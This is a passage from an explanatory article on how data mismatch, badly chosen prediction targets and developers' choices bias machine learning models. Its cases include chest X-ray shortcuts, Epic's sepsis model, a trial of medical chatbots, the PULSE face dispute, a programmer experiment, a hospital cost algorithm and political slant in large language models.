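| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
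| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the source gave no clue to the diagnosis, the network did about equally well everywhere. As the source became more informative, the network did better on the familiar hospitals but no better on the Indiana data. This is strong evidence that the shortcut inflated the test score. It is less certain whether the shortcut also made the network worse at reading unfamiliar X-rays, because the Indiana estimates are rough, based on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

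The study also contains a severe label shift. The researchers set each network's threshold to catch about 95 per cent of pneumonia cases. When the network trained at Mount Sinai flagged an X-ray from that hospital, it was right 48 per cent of the time, but at NIH it was right only 1.4 per cent of the time. Most of that drop comes from the lower rate of pneumonia at NIH, which was 1.2 per cent. At that rate, the figure would have fallen to about 2 per cent even if the network had cleared healthy patients as well as it did at Mount Sinai.

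Developing a separate model for each hospital would not necessarily remove the shortcuts. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images.

A shortcut can be useless even if it works in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. An external test might not expose the problem, because most hospitals use such tubes. The model could then miss the collapse in patients who haven't yet received a tube, who most need the diagnosis.

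### The sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outsiders began to test it, whereas the X-ray networks were experiments. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, from the health records company Epic, calculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes so that doctors can start treatment early.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores of Epic's sepsis model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported one between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of stays, of which about one in eight involved sepsis, and missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed it.

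The researchers' own explanation mainly concerns what the model was trained to predict, although people often cite this as a case of data mismatch. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in. So part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from testing the model on a different task, and might have appeared even in the hospitals that supplied the training data.

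Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 198,494 hospital visits in and around Boston. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 for the same patients and the same scores, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

Comparisons between hospitals provide better evidence of data mismatch. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, though those tests may have defined sepsis differently. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used a single definition in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested both versions on 227,091 visits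 at four American health systems. The first version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Since the model and the definition were the same at every site, differences in patients and hospital practices are the most likely explanation.

The second version did better at all four health systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had changed the type of model and addressed several criticisms of the original, and each health system had also tuned the new version on its own records. Because all four did this, nobody can tell from the study how much the tuning helped. Even so, at thresholds chosen to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

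### Medical advice from chatbots

Developers train large language models on such varied text that it is hard to say which inputs lie outside the training distribution. But tests of a model can still differ from how people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured such a difference in a randomised trial run from Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

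Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with symptoms and agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might suspect. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website.

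When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 per cent. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right response about as often as these people did and named relevant conditions significantly more often.

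Part of the loss occurred before the models answered. In conversation, the models had only what users chose to type, so they mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 per cent of the time. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. This resembles a covariate shift, from a doctor's full description to a user's partial one. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

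Most of the loss came later, because people often left a relevant condition out of their answers even when a model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. This can hardly be called data mismatch, since the model had already produced a correct answer. A company that measured only how well the model predicts would miss this problem, however good its test data were.

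Common substitutes for testing with people didn't reveal the problem. Scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the same model. Simulated patients, played by a language model, named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and their results on different scenarios didn't match those of real people.

The trial took place in late 2024, so its models are now old, and the participants only imagined their symptoms. A better conversation may recover some of the loss. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested two kinds of chatbot, built on the same language model, with 802 American adults preparing to see a doctor. One followed a set procedure, which included asking for clinical background, and the other had only minimal instructions. Users rated the structured chatbot higher, as did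 clinicians who didn't know which was which. The result is encouraging, but preparing for an appointment is easier than deciding whether to call an ambulance, and the study measured the quality of the conversations, not whether people reached the right decision.

### Wider data and reweighting

The most obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of cases. The variety of the data matters more than the amount. The firm would learn very little about applicants abroad from a million more applications to the same office.

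The X-ray study gives this remedy some support. The network trained on data from both places had the highest AUC in Indiana, at 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on data from only one, although the margins of error overlap. But pooling the data also produced the misleading test score of 0.931. Training on data from more places can therefore improve a model but make its test score less reliable, unless the developers keep at least one source entirely out of training.

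In safety-critical work, the missing data may also be too expensive or too dangerous to gather, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. For example, it would be dangerous and expensive to crash cars on the road just to collect more data on crashes.

It is still unclear whether the very large training sets behind current language models have reduced failures of this kind. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it an open question whether real users will benefit. The improvement in the sepsis model does not show that larger training sets help, because the improved version had a new design and drew on records from the hospitals that would use it.

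If the archive contains the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions, the developers can reweight it. They multiply each training case's penalty by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

Averaging over the training distribution means multiplying each loss by P(x), which cancels the P(x) in the ratio and leaves Q(x). So, under covariate shift,

E_P[w(x) × ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)].

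The developers can now use data they already have to minimise the loss they care about. They need recent applications to estimate Q(x), but they don't need to know whether those applicants are suitable.

The price is precision. Suppose career changers make up 10 per cent of 1,000 old records but half of new applicants. Each of their 100 records gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the other 900 gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A standard formula for the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

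(100 × 5 + 900 × 0.56)² / (100 × 5² + 900 × 0.56²) ≈ 360.

The firm has 1,000 records but can estimate its error rate only about as precisely as it could with 360 (calculated using the unrounded weight). If career changers had been 1 per cent of the archive, that number would be about 40, because ten people's records would represent half of the applicants.

If the archive contains no career changers, P(x) is zero for them and the ratio is undefined. No weighting can supply information about people who aren't in the data. Reweighting by x also can't correct a concept shift, because the old labels are wrong for the new job, whatever their weight.

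### Monitoring and retraining

Developers can't plan for every change, so many monitor the model once it is in use. A typical detector compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as this month's applications with last year's, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

With enough data, a statistical test for shift will flag almost any difference. If the training data and the data in use each held 100,000 applications, a rise in the share of women from 50 to 50.6 per cent would be statistically significant, though it would probably make no difference to the model's accuracy. Engineers who receive such alarms every day may stop reading them. But a detector that looks only at inputs will miss a pure concept shift. If the firm changes its software and the same kinds of people keep applying, the CVs will look the same as before.

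An alarm that data have changed may not show engineers the cause or the right response. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, gives the example of a shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. A detector reports a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. The engineers should wait if an advertising campaign aimed at older people has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, retrain the model if a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, and repair the software if someone has altered the format of the data. The detector gives the same alarm in all three cases. If the engineers retrain the model on corrupt data, they will build the fault into the next version.

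Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose finding the cause of a shift by mapping what influences what, from customers' behaviour through the data processing to the final decision. For example, if overall activity has fallen but activity within each age group hasn't, a change in the mix of ages explains the fall. The proposal is sensible, but it is a plan for research rather than a tested tool. It also depends on someone having drawn the right map, and some searches would still fail to find the cause.

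Other detectors check cases individually and flag any that are unlike the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The firm could use such a detector to send unusual CVs to a human recruiter, which would limit the damage even if nobody knew why those CVs were unusual.

To learn whether a shift has done harm, the firm needs correct labels for recent cases, and these often arrive late or not at all. It may take a year to find out whether a new employee is good at the job. The firm never finds out how the people it rejected would have done, so the model's decisions determine which cases are available for retraining. The overall error rate can also look steady while the model fails for a small group of applicants.

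A hospital or firm can avoid some of these problems by testing the model on its own cases before acting on the results. In Boston, Dutta and colleagues trained the second sepsis model on local records from early 2023, then ran it on patients from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, so that its alerts couldn't influence treatment during the test. They found no decline in performance over those months. At one reasonable threshold, the model identified 82 per cent of sepsis cases, and about one in nine of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The hospitals could use these figures from their own patients to decide whether the model was good enough, though they would need to repeat the test as their patients and practices changed.

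## Do programmers' prejudices get into the models they build?

A model learns its rule from examples, not from its programmers' opinions. A prejudiced programmer could still add a rule of their own, such as one that marks down career gaps, or let their opinions influence smaller decisions about the data and features. It is hard to establish how often this happens and how much it matters compared with the data.

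In 1988, as ACM Queue recounts, the UK's Commission for Racial Equality found a medical school guilty of discrimination because its algorithm for shortlisting interview candidates was biased against women and applicants with non-European names. That bias could have come from a programmer's own prejudice or from past decisions by prejudiced staff, so the biased result alone doesn't show that the programmer was prejudiced.

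People who study biased models disagree about whether the bias comes from the programmers or the data. Programmers are an unrepresentative group and may pass on their attitudes without noticing. But if the data is the cause, any competent programmer would have built much the same model. A firm's view on this should decide whether it hires or trains its programmers differently or spends the money on better records.

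### The argument over a blurred photograph

In June 2020, a Twitter user announced an online demonstration of PULSE, a program by researchers at Duke University that turns a pixelated picture of a face into a sharp one. A pixelated picture doesn't contain enough information to recover the original, so PULSE searches for an invented face that would match the input picture when pixelated. The invented faces come from StyleGAN, a neural network that generates realistic portraits. When another user gave PULSE a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

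Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, replied that machine learning systems "are biased when data is biased". He said the network had learned from a collection of mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered that "you can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias". Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) describes the week of argument that followed, which ended with LeCun quitting Twitter.

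LeCun had good evidence about this particular program. The Duke team added a section to their paper saying that StyleGAN produces white faces much more often than others. They cited a study by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6 per cent of generated faces looked white and 10.1 per cent looked black. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, when the team trained their system on a more diverse collection, it got people's race right between 79 and 90 per cent of the time.

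LeCun also made a more general argument, which Andrey Kurenkov describes, along with the replies, in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient. LeCun said that some years earlier, developers had designed most features by hand, and their choices were a major source of bias. Modern networks learn their own features from raw pixels. He argued that choosing one type of network over another won't make a system favour one type of person, so most of the remaining bias must come from the data. He denied having said that data were the only cause, and listed four others: the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it.

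Gebru's argument went beyond this one program. In a tutorial that month, she said that many people now understood the need for diverse datasets but had stopped there, ignoring social and structural problems. A face recognition system can be equally accurate for everyone and still do harm, depending on who uses it and on whom. People also decide which data to collect, which tests count as success and whether to release the result. Charles Isbell, another computer scientist in the debate, objected that blaming the data takes responsibility away from the designers, who then have less reason to examine their own assumptions.

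Even for PULSE, the data were probably not the whole explanation. The AI Incident Database describes an experiment in which the artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model and the same picture of Obama but started the search from different random points. He got more faces that weren't white. So the network could produce such faces, but the Duke team's search method seldom found them.

The choice of loss function can matter too. Suppose that 70 per cent of the faces that fit a blurred picture have light skin, coded as 1, and 30 per cent have dark skin, coded as 0. A model that has to give one answer and minimises the average squared error will answer with the mean, 0.7. A model that minimises the average absolute error will answer with the median, 1, so it will never show a face with dark skin. El Mahdi El Mhamdi made a similar argument against LeCun on Twitter, although he expected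 squared error, not absolute error, to make almost everyone look white. The example still supports his main point that developers can get different results from the same data.

Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that the Duke researchers were prejudiced. Much of the disagreement was about who should take responsibility for a skewed dataset, and people can disagree about that even when they agree about how the dataset affected the model.

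### Four hundred programmers with the same task

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, compared the two explanations in an experiment. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to build a model that predicts people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer then applied their model to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions in total. The scores came from an international test of adults' skills run by the OECD, so the researchers could compare the predictions with people's actual results.

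They assigned the engineers at random to four groups, which received:

- skewed training data and no help (the control group);
- representative training data;
- the skewed data, with a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- the skewed data, the reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample, for example by reweighting.

In their registered plan for the trial, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the skewed data a "dataset of convenience", containing people who fit the stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. The selection worked against women. A sample like this exaggerates any real difference between men's and women's scores, and a model trained on it will learn the exaggeration. The fault was a data mismatch, because the individual scores were correct but the sample differed from the representative population on which the researchers tested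 the models.

Most of the engineers were students whose grades depended on how accurate their predictions were for that representative population. The researchers also varied the rewards at random within each group to see whether stronger incentives would reduce bias. To test directly for discrimination, they included pairs of candidates identical except for gender and compared their predicted scores.

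Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But about a third of the benefit of better data came through how hard the engineers worked. Those with representative data spent more hours on the task and responded more to incentives, presumably because an extra hour of work achieved more with good data.

The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code than other engineers. They also gave the engineers an implicit association test about gender and careers, which measures how quickly people pair words for men or women with words for work or family. Engineers who showed little bias on this test didn't write less biased code either.

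### How strong is the evidence against prejudice?

The experiment is good evidence that skewed data can bias a model regardless of who builds it, but weaker evidence that programmers' prejudices don't matter.

The researchers could randomise the data but not the programmers' attitudes. Their result about data therefore measures the effect of a deliberate change, while their results about gender, ethnicity and implicit bias compare people who may differ in other ways. Psychologists also dispute how well the implicit association test predicts behaviour, and a programmer could hold a strong prejudice that the test didn't detect.

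Some of the comparisons involve few people. Women made up 29 per cent of the 400 engineers, or about 116, which is about 29 in each of the four groups. Only about 5 per cent, or roughly 20 people, were black or Latino. With groups this small, the researchers could easily miss a moderate difference.

How much of the bias comes from the data also depends on how skewed the data are. If the researchers had used a milder skew, the data would have explained less of the bias, and if they had recruited only strongly sexist programmers, the programmers might have explained more. The finding that the bias came mostly from the data therefore applies to this dataset and these programmers, and another firm could find a different split.

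About 80 per cent of the engineers came from a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university. They had an average of 1.2 years' work experience, though 31 per cent had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged 3.9 years' experience. These are reasonable substitutes for professional developers, since large internet companies often hire graduates of the bootcamp. Their working conditions were less typical, because the engineers knew they would be judged on a representative population and that anyone who let a prejudice distort the predictions would score lower.

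A firm often imposes no such penalty. Its test data come from the same archive as its training data, so a developer who corrects a skew may see the test score fall. Developers may also lack the time to look for the problem. Beresford's doctoral thesis, which included workshops at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, found that fast-paced development leaves little room for the slower thinking needed to address algorithmic bias, and that pressure for quick results may lead people to favour work with immediate, tangible benefits. Skewed data and prejudiced decisions are then more likely to go uncorrected.

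Cowgill and colleagues say that many of their results may be specific to this setting. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Cowgill's CV (2026) lists it as a 2020 conference paper and shows no later version under review or in progress. One experiment is weak evidence for a general claim about programmers, but it is much better evidence than a Twitter argument because it compares what different people built from the same data.

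### Reminders, training and mixed teams

The same experiment tested three common proposals for dealing with bias among developers, and none of them worked quite as their supporters might hope.

The simple reminder made the models more accurate, mainly by reducing variance and not bias. Here "bias" has its statistical meaning, a systematic error. Suppose a woman's true score is 270 and many engineers build models to predict it. Their predictions average 260, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average squared error is then

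(270 − 260)² + 20² = 100 + 400 = 500.

If a reminder makes the engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the average squared error falls to 100 + 225 = 325, but the predictions are still 10 points too low on average. If the models underestimate women in general by that much, such a reminder will make the predictions more accurate but no fairer.

The technical guidance reduced bias in the models of engineers who understood it, but most didn't, and their models were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The engineers who understood the guidance may have been better programmers to begin with, so their results don't show that training works as long as people pay attention. Engineers were assigned to groups at random, so the fair comparison is between everyone who received the guidance paper and everyone who received only the reminder. On that comparison,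 handing out a paper looks like a poor remedy. A longer course, or a colleague who checks that the correction has been made properly, might do better, but the experiment didn't test either.

Women's models were no less biased than men's, but two men's prediction errors were more likely to be similar than a man's and a woman's. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions therefore improved performance more than averaging two men's.

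The reason is a standard piece of statistics. If two models' random errors each have a variance of 400 and a correlation of ρ (rho), the error of their average has a variance of

400 × (1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging two models' predictions reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. In an invented example, the error of the average has a variance of 360 when the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 240 when the correlation is 0.2. But if both models put women's scores 10 points too low, their average will also be 10 points too low.

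VentureBeat, which corrected its headline and article after misinterpreting the paper, concluded that more diverse teams would reduce the chance of compounding biases. That is reasonable if the team combines separately built models. The experiment shows much less about teams that discuss and build one model together, as most firms do. A mixed team might notice that a dataset leaves people out, but the researchers couldn't observe this because the engineers worked alone.

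People can also be prejudiced against their own group. Feld, Ip and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Overcoming Gender Barriers in Tech*, found that employers wrongly expected women to be worse programmers than men, and that female employers believed this most strongly. A firm would therefore be unwise to rely on hiring women to correct a model, though there are other good reasons to hire them.

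### Choosing the wrong target

The engineers in the experiment had no say in the most important decision, which was what the models should predict. The researchers had already chosen mathematics scores, a fairly direct measure of how well someone does mathematics. Developers in a firm often have to choose the target themselves, and a bad choice can do a great deal of harm even if the developers don't dislike anyone.

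Suppose the developers of the screening model realise that the old recruiters' decisions are a poor guide to who will do the job well. They switch to a target that looks better, which is whether a supervisor later rated the employee as good. Half the employees in each of two groups, A and B, are in fact good workers. Past supervisors recognised 90 per cent of the good workers in group A but only 60 per cent of those in group B, and never gave a good rating to a bad worker. Now imagine a model that predicts these ratings perfectly, with 1,000 applicants from each group:

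| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 500 | 500 |
| Good workers the model invites | 450 | 300 |
| Good workers the model rejects | 50 | 200 |
| Share of all applicants invited | 45% | 30% |

The groups are equally good, but the model selects 50% more applicants from group A than from group B and rejects four times as many good workers from group B as from group A. Its error rate on held-out data is zero because the same supervisors gave those ratings. More records of the same kind would only confirm the pattern. This can happen without any data mismatch, since the next applicants may come from the same population as the old employees.

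The developers could try to hide group membership from the model. If nothing in an application gave a clue to the group, and the two groups were equally large, the model could learn only that a good worker has a 75 per cent chance of a good rating (the average of 90 and 60). It would then treat good workers from both groups alike. In practice, names, schools, clubs and career gaps often give clues, and the model will learn to use any that help predict the ratings. Deleting the column that records the group therefore does little if the rest of the application reveals it.

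Arithmetic could also repair the predictions if the firm knew how often supervisors had overlooked good workers. It would divide each group's rate of good ratings by the share of good workers whom supervisors recognised:

0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5 and 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5.

But the firm can't know the 90 and 60 per cent without some other measure of who is good at the job. If it had one, it could probably have used that as the target.

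Ratings of real programmers can be skewed in this way. The economist Clémentine Van Effenterre and her co-authors found that evaluators rated women's coding 12 per cent of a standard deviation lower than men's, and that automated measures of performance left about half of the gap unexplained. Showing evaluators those measures didn't narrow the gap. The gap was absent in an experiment where evaluators and coders had no video contact, even when evaluators knew the coder's gender. A firm that wanted to predict coding ability would therefore do better to train its model on ratings of the code than on ratings given after a conversation. If the gap was due to prejudice, a developer who used the ratings would have passed on the evaluators' prejudice without sharing it.

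### When cost stood in for illness

The best-known real case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated needs extra help, such as additional nurses and appointments. Many chose the patients using commercial algorithms that gave each patient a risk score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, along with the scores that one widely used algorithm had given them.

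The algorithm's developers had chosen to predict the cost of a patient's care. This made some sense because sick people generally cost more, insurers have complete records of what they pay, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. The developers had also left race out of the features. The predictions were about equally accurate for both races, since black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same.

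But patients with the same costs weren't equally healthy. Care for black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to unequal access to care and to worse treatment, which can create distrust. So a black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

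To measure the effect on admission, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase measures how unfair the selection was, but a new algorithm wouldn't necessarily produce the same change, because the simulation relied on knowing how sick each patient was.

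The researchers then trained their own models on the same features to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developers and the patient features were the same in both cases, so changing the target alone nearly doubled the share of black patients.

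The researchers contacted the company that made the algorithm. The company confirmed the problem in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients, and worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Among patients with the same score, this reduced the excess illness of black patients over white patients by 84 per cent. The company did this without collecting a more diverse set of patients or replacing its programmers.

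The change was possible because the patients' records included direct evidence of their health, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Without these, the researchers would have seen only that the algorithm predicted costs well for both races, and might have found nothing wrong.

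## How do developers' views and choices shape large language models?

The developers of the hospital algorithm could correct much of its bias by changing one target. A large language model writes answers on almost any subject, including abortion, immigration and elections, and its developers can influence those answers in several ways. They select the text it learns from, hire people to rate its answers, and tell those raters what to look for. Some publish a specification of how the model should behave, and many add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see.

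Developers' choices can slant a large language model's answers. The slant may come from someone's prejudice, a deliberate company policy or an accident, and readers usually can't tell which.

### Models from different makers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from the United States, Europe, Russia, China and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported. They chose descriptions over direct political questions because models answer such questions inconsistently and people seldom use them that way. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also gave the figures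 61 kinds of label, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the scores for each label.

The contrast was greatest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages.

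Developers' influence on a model is hard to separate from that of its training data. A Chinese company probably trains on more Chinese text than an American one does, and that text probably praises different people. Comparing models from one country in one language removes part of the problem. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality and the environment, while Grok was relatively favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. The language of the question can't explain that difference, although the two companies may have trained on different English text.

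The paper's title overstates what the study could establish. Buyl and colleagues measured the models' assessments but not their developers' views, and they didn't try to identify causes because companies disclose too little about their methods. One result also gives some reason to doubt that Grok simply reflects the views of xAI's founder, Elon Musk. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't known for sharing his views, resembled Grok more than they resembled Gemini.

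### Selecting the training text

Training a language model begins with pre-training on a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Developers decide which collections to use and how to filter them, so they could remove websites whose politics they dislike.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the public training data of three models and used other language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 per cent of the pre-training documents leaned left or right, but the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one.

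The researchers then looked at eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they scored the text by

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents),

and compared the result with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. Across the different models and stages of training, the correlation averaged 0.88. This is what one would expect if models picked up their positions from the text, but it doesn't prove that changing the text would change the answers. With only eight issues, the individual correlations are also imprecise.

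Developers' prejudices probably explain little of this skew. The pre-training collections barely overlapped and their curators had filtered them differently, yet the positions expressed in them on the eight issues were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. The skew looks more like an accident of what people publish online. Still, a company that knows about the skew has arguably adopted a policy, whether it leaves the skew alone or filters the text to remove it.

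### Rating the answers

A base model continues text and isn't much good at answering questions. In post-training, developers first train it on example conversations and then on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The standard mathematical model gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

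1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the firm wants a language model to write assessments of job applicants. Raters compare two assessments of the same CV, and only the first treats a career gap as a weakness. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the first, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The developers set the strength of the penalty, β (beta). If training works perfectly,

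new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

If the original model was equally likely to write either assessment and β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model will count the gap against the applicant 98 per cent of the time, although four in ten raters disagreed. Real training is messier, but it can turn a modest preference among raters into a nearly uniform one in the model.

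The raters in this example may be prejudiced against people with career gaps. The firm could counter that prejudice with a policy, such as guidelines that tell raters to ignore gaps. The amplification could be an accident if nobody had worked out what the chosen β would do.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to measure what post-training adds. They took seven small models from seven companies, each available as both a base model and a finished chatbot, and gave them short descriptions of disputes between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' positions and kept the 31 scenarios in which most models answered the two questions consistently.

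Bladon and Bent reported the results in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is close to neutral. After post-training, it scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model in the direction that the researchers associated with its maker's country.

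That pattern is weaker than it first appears. If each direction were a coin toss, at least six of the seven would match about 6 per cent of the time, although a test that also considered the size of the shifts made chance look less likely. For the three Western models, a match meant only that the model had moved away from China. Mistral, the French model, was unfavourable to France when questioned in English. Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and one moved away from China.

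The contrast in the paper's title is also too sharp, because post-training uses data as well. Ceron and colleagues found that the example conversations for the model Olmo 3 contained 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, a stronger skew than in any of the pre-training collections. But they found that the base model already leaned the same way as the finished one, whereas most of Bladon and Bent's base models looked neutral. The two studies asked about different subjects. Base models are also bad at answering questionnaires, so a multiple-choice test may miss a base model's lean.

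Neither study identifies anyone's motive. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a company could have given its model a national preference deliberately or as a side effect of training it to be helpful and harmless.

### Written rules for behaviour

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) cites a principle from the company's published Model Spec that ChatGPT should be objective by default and leave the user in control. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) similarly says that Claude should avoid offering unrequested political opinions, use neutral terms where it can, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked.

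These documents can affect training directly. Anthropic has written short descriptions of character traits and used them in training since early 2024, rewarding the model for answers that better match them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

A developer's views shape a model most visibly through published policy, because the company states what it wants. People can still object to the policy. Anthropic, for example, wants its model to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views, and discourages it from pushing people to question their perspectives. A campaigner for social change might call that a bias towards the status quo. Publishing the policy at least lets critics tell whether they object to a rule or the model is failing to follow it.

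### The system prompt

Anyone with access to the system prompt can change a deployed model's answers by editing a few sentences, whereas the other channels require training, which takes time and money. The model reads the system prompt together with the user's message, which also makes prompt injection possible.

Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's answers a good deal, but they don't erase what the model has learned. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt moved many models towards answers that more users trusted. When Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its preference for China on one version of the test fell from +3.09 to +1.37.

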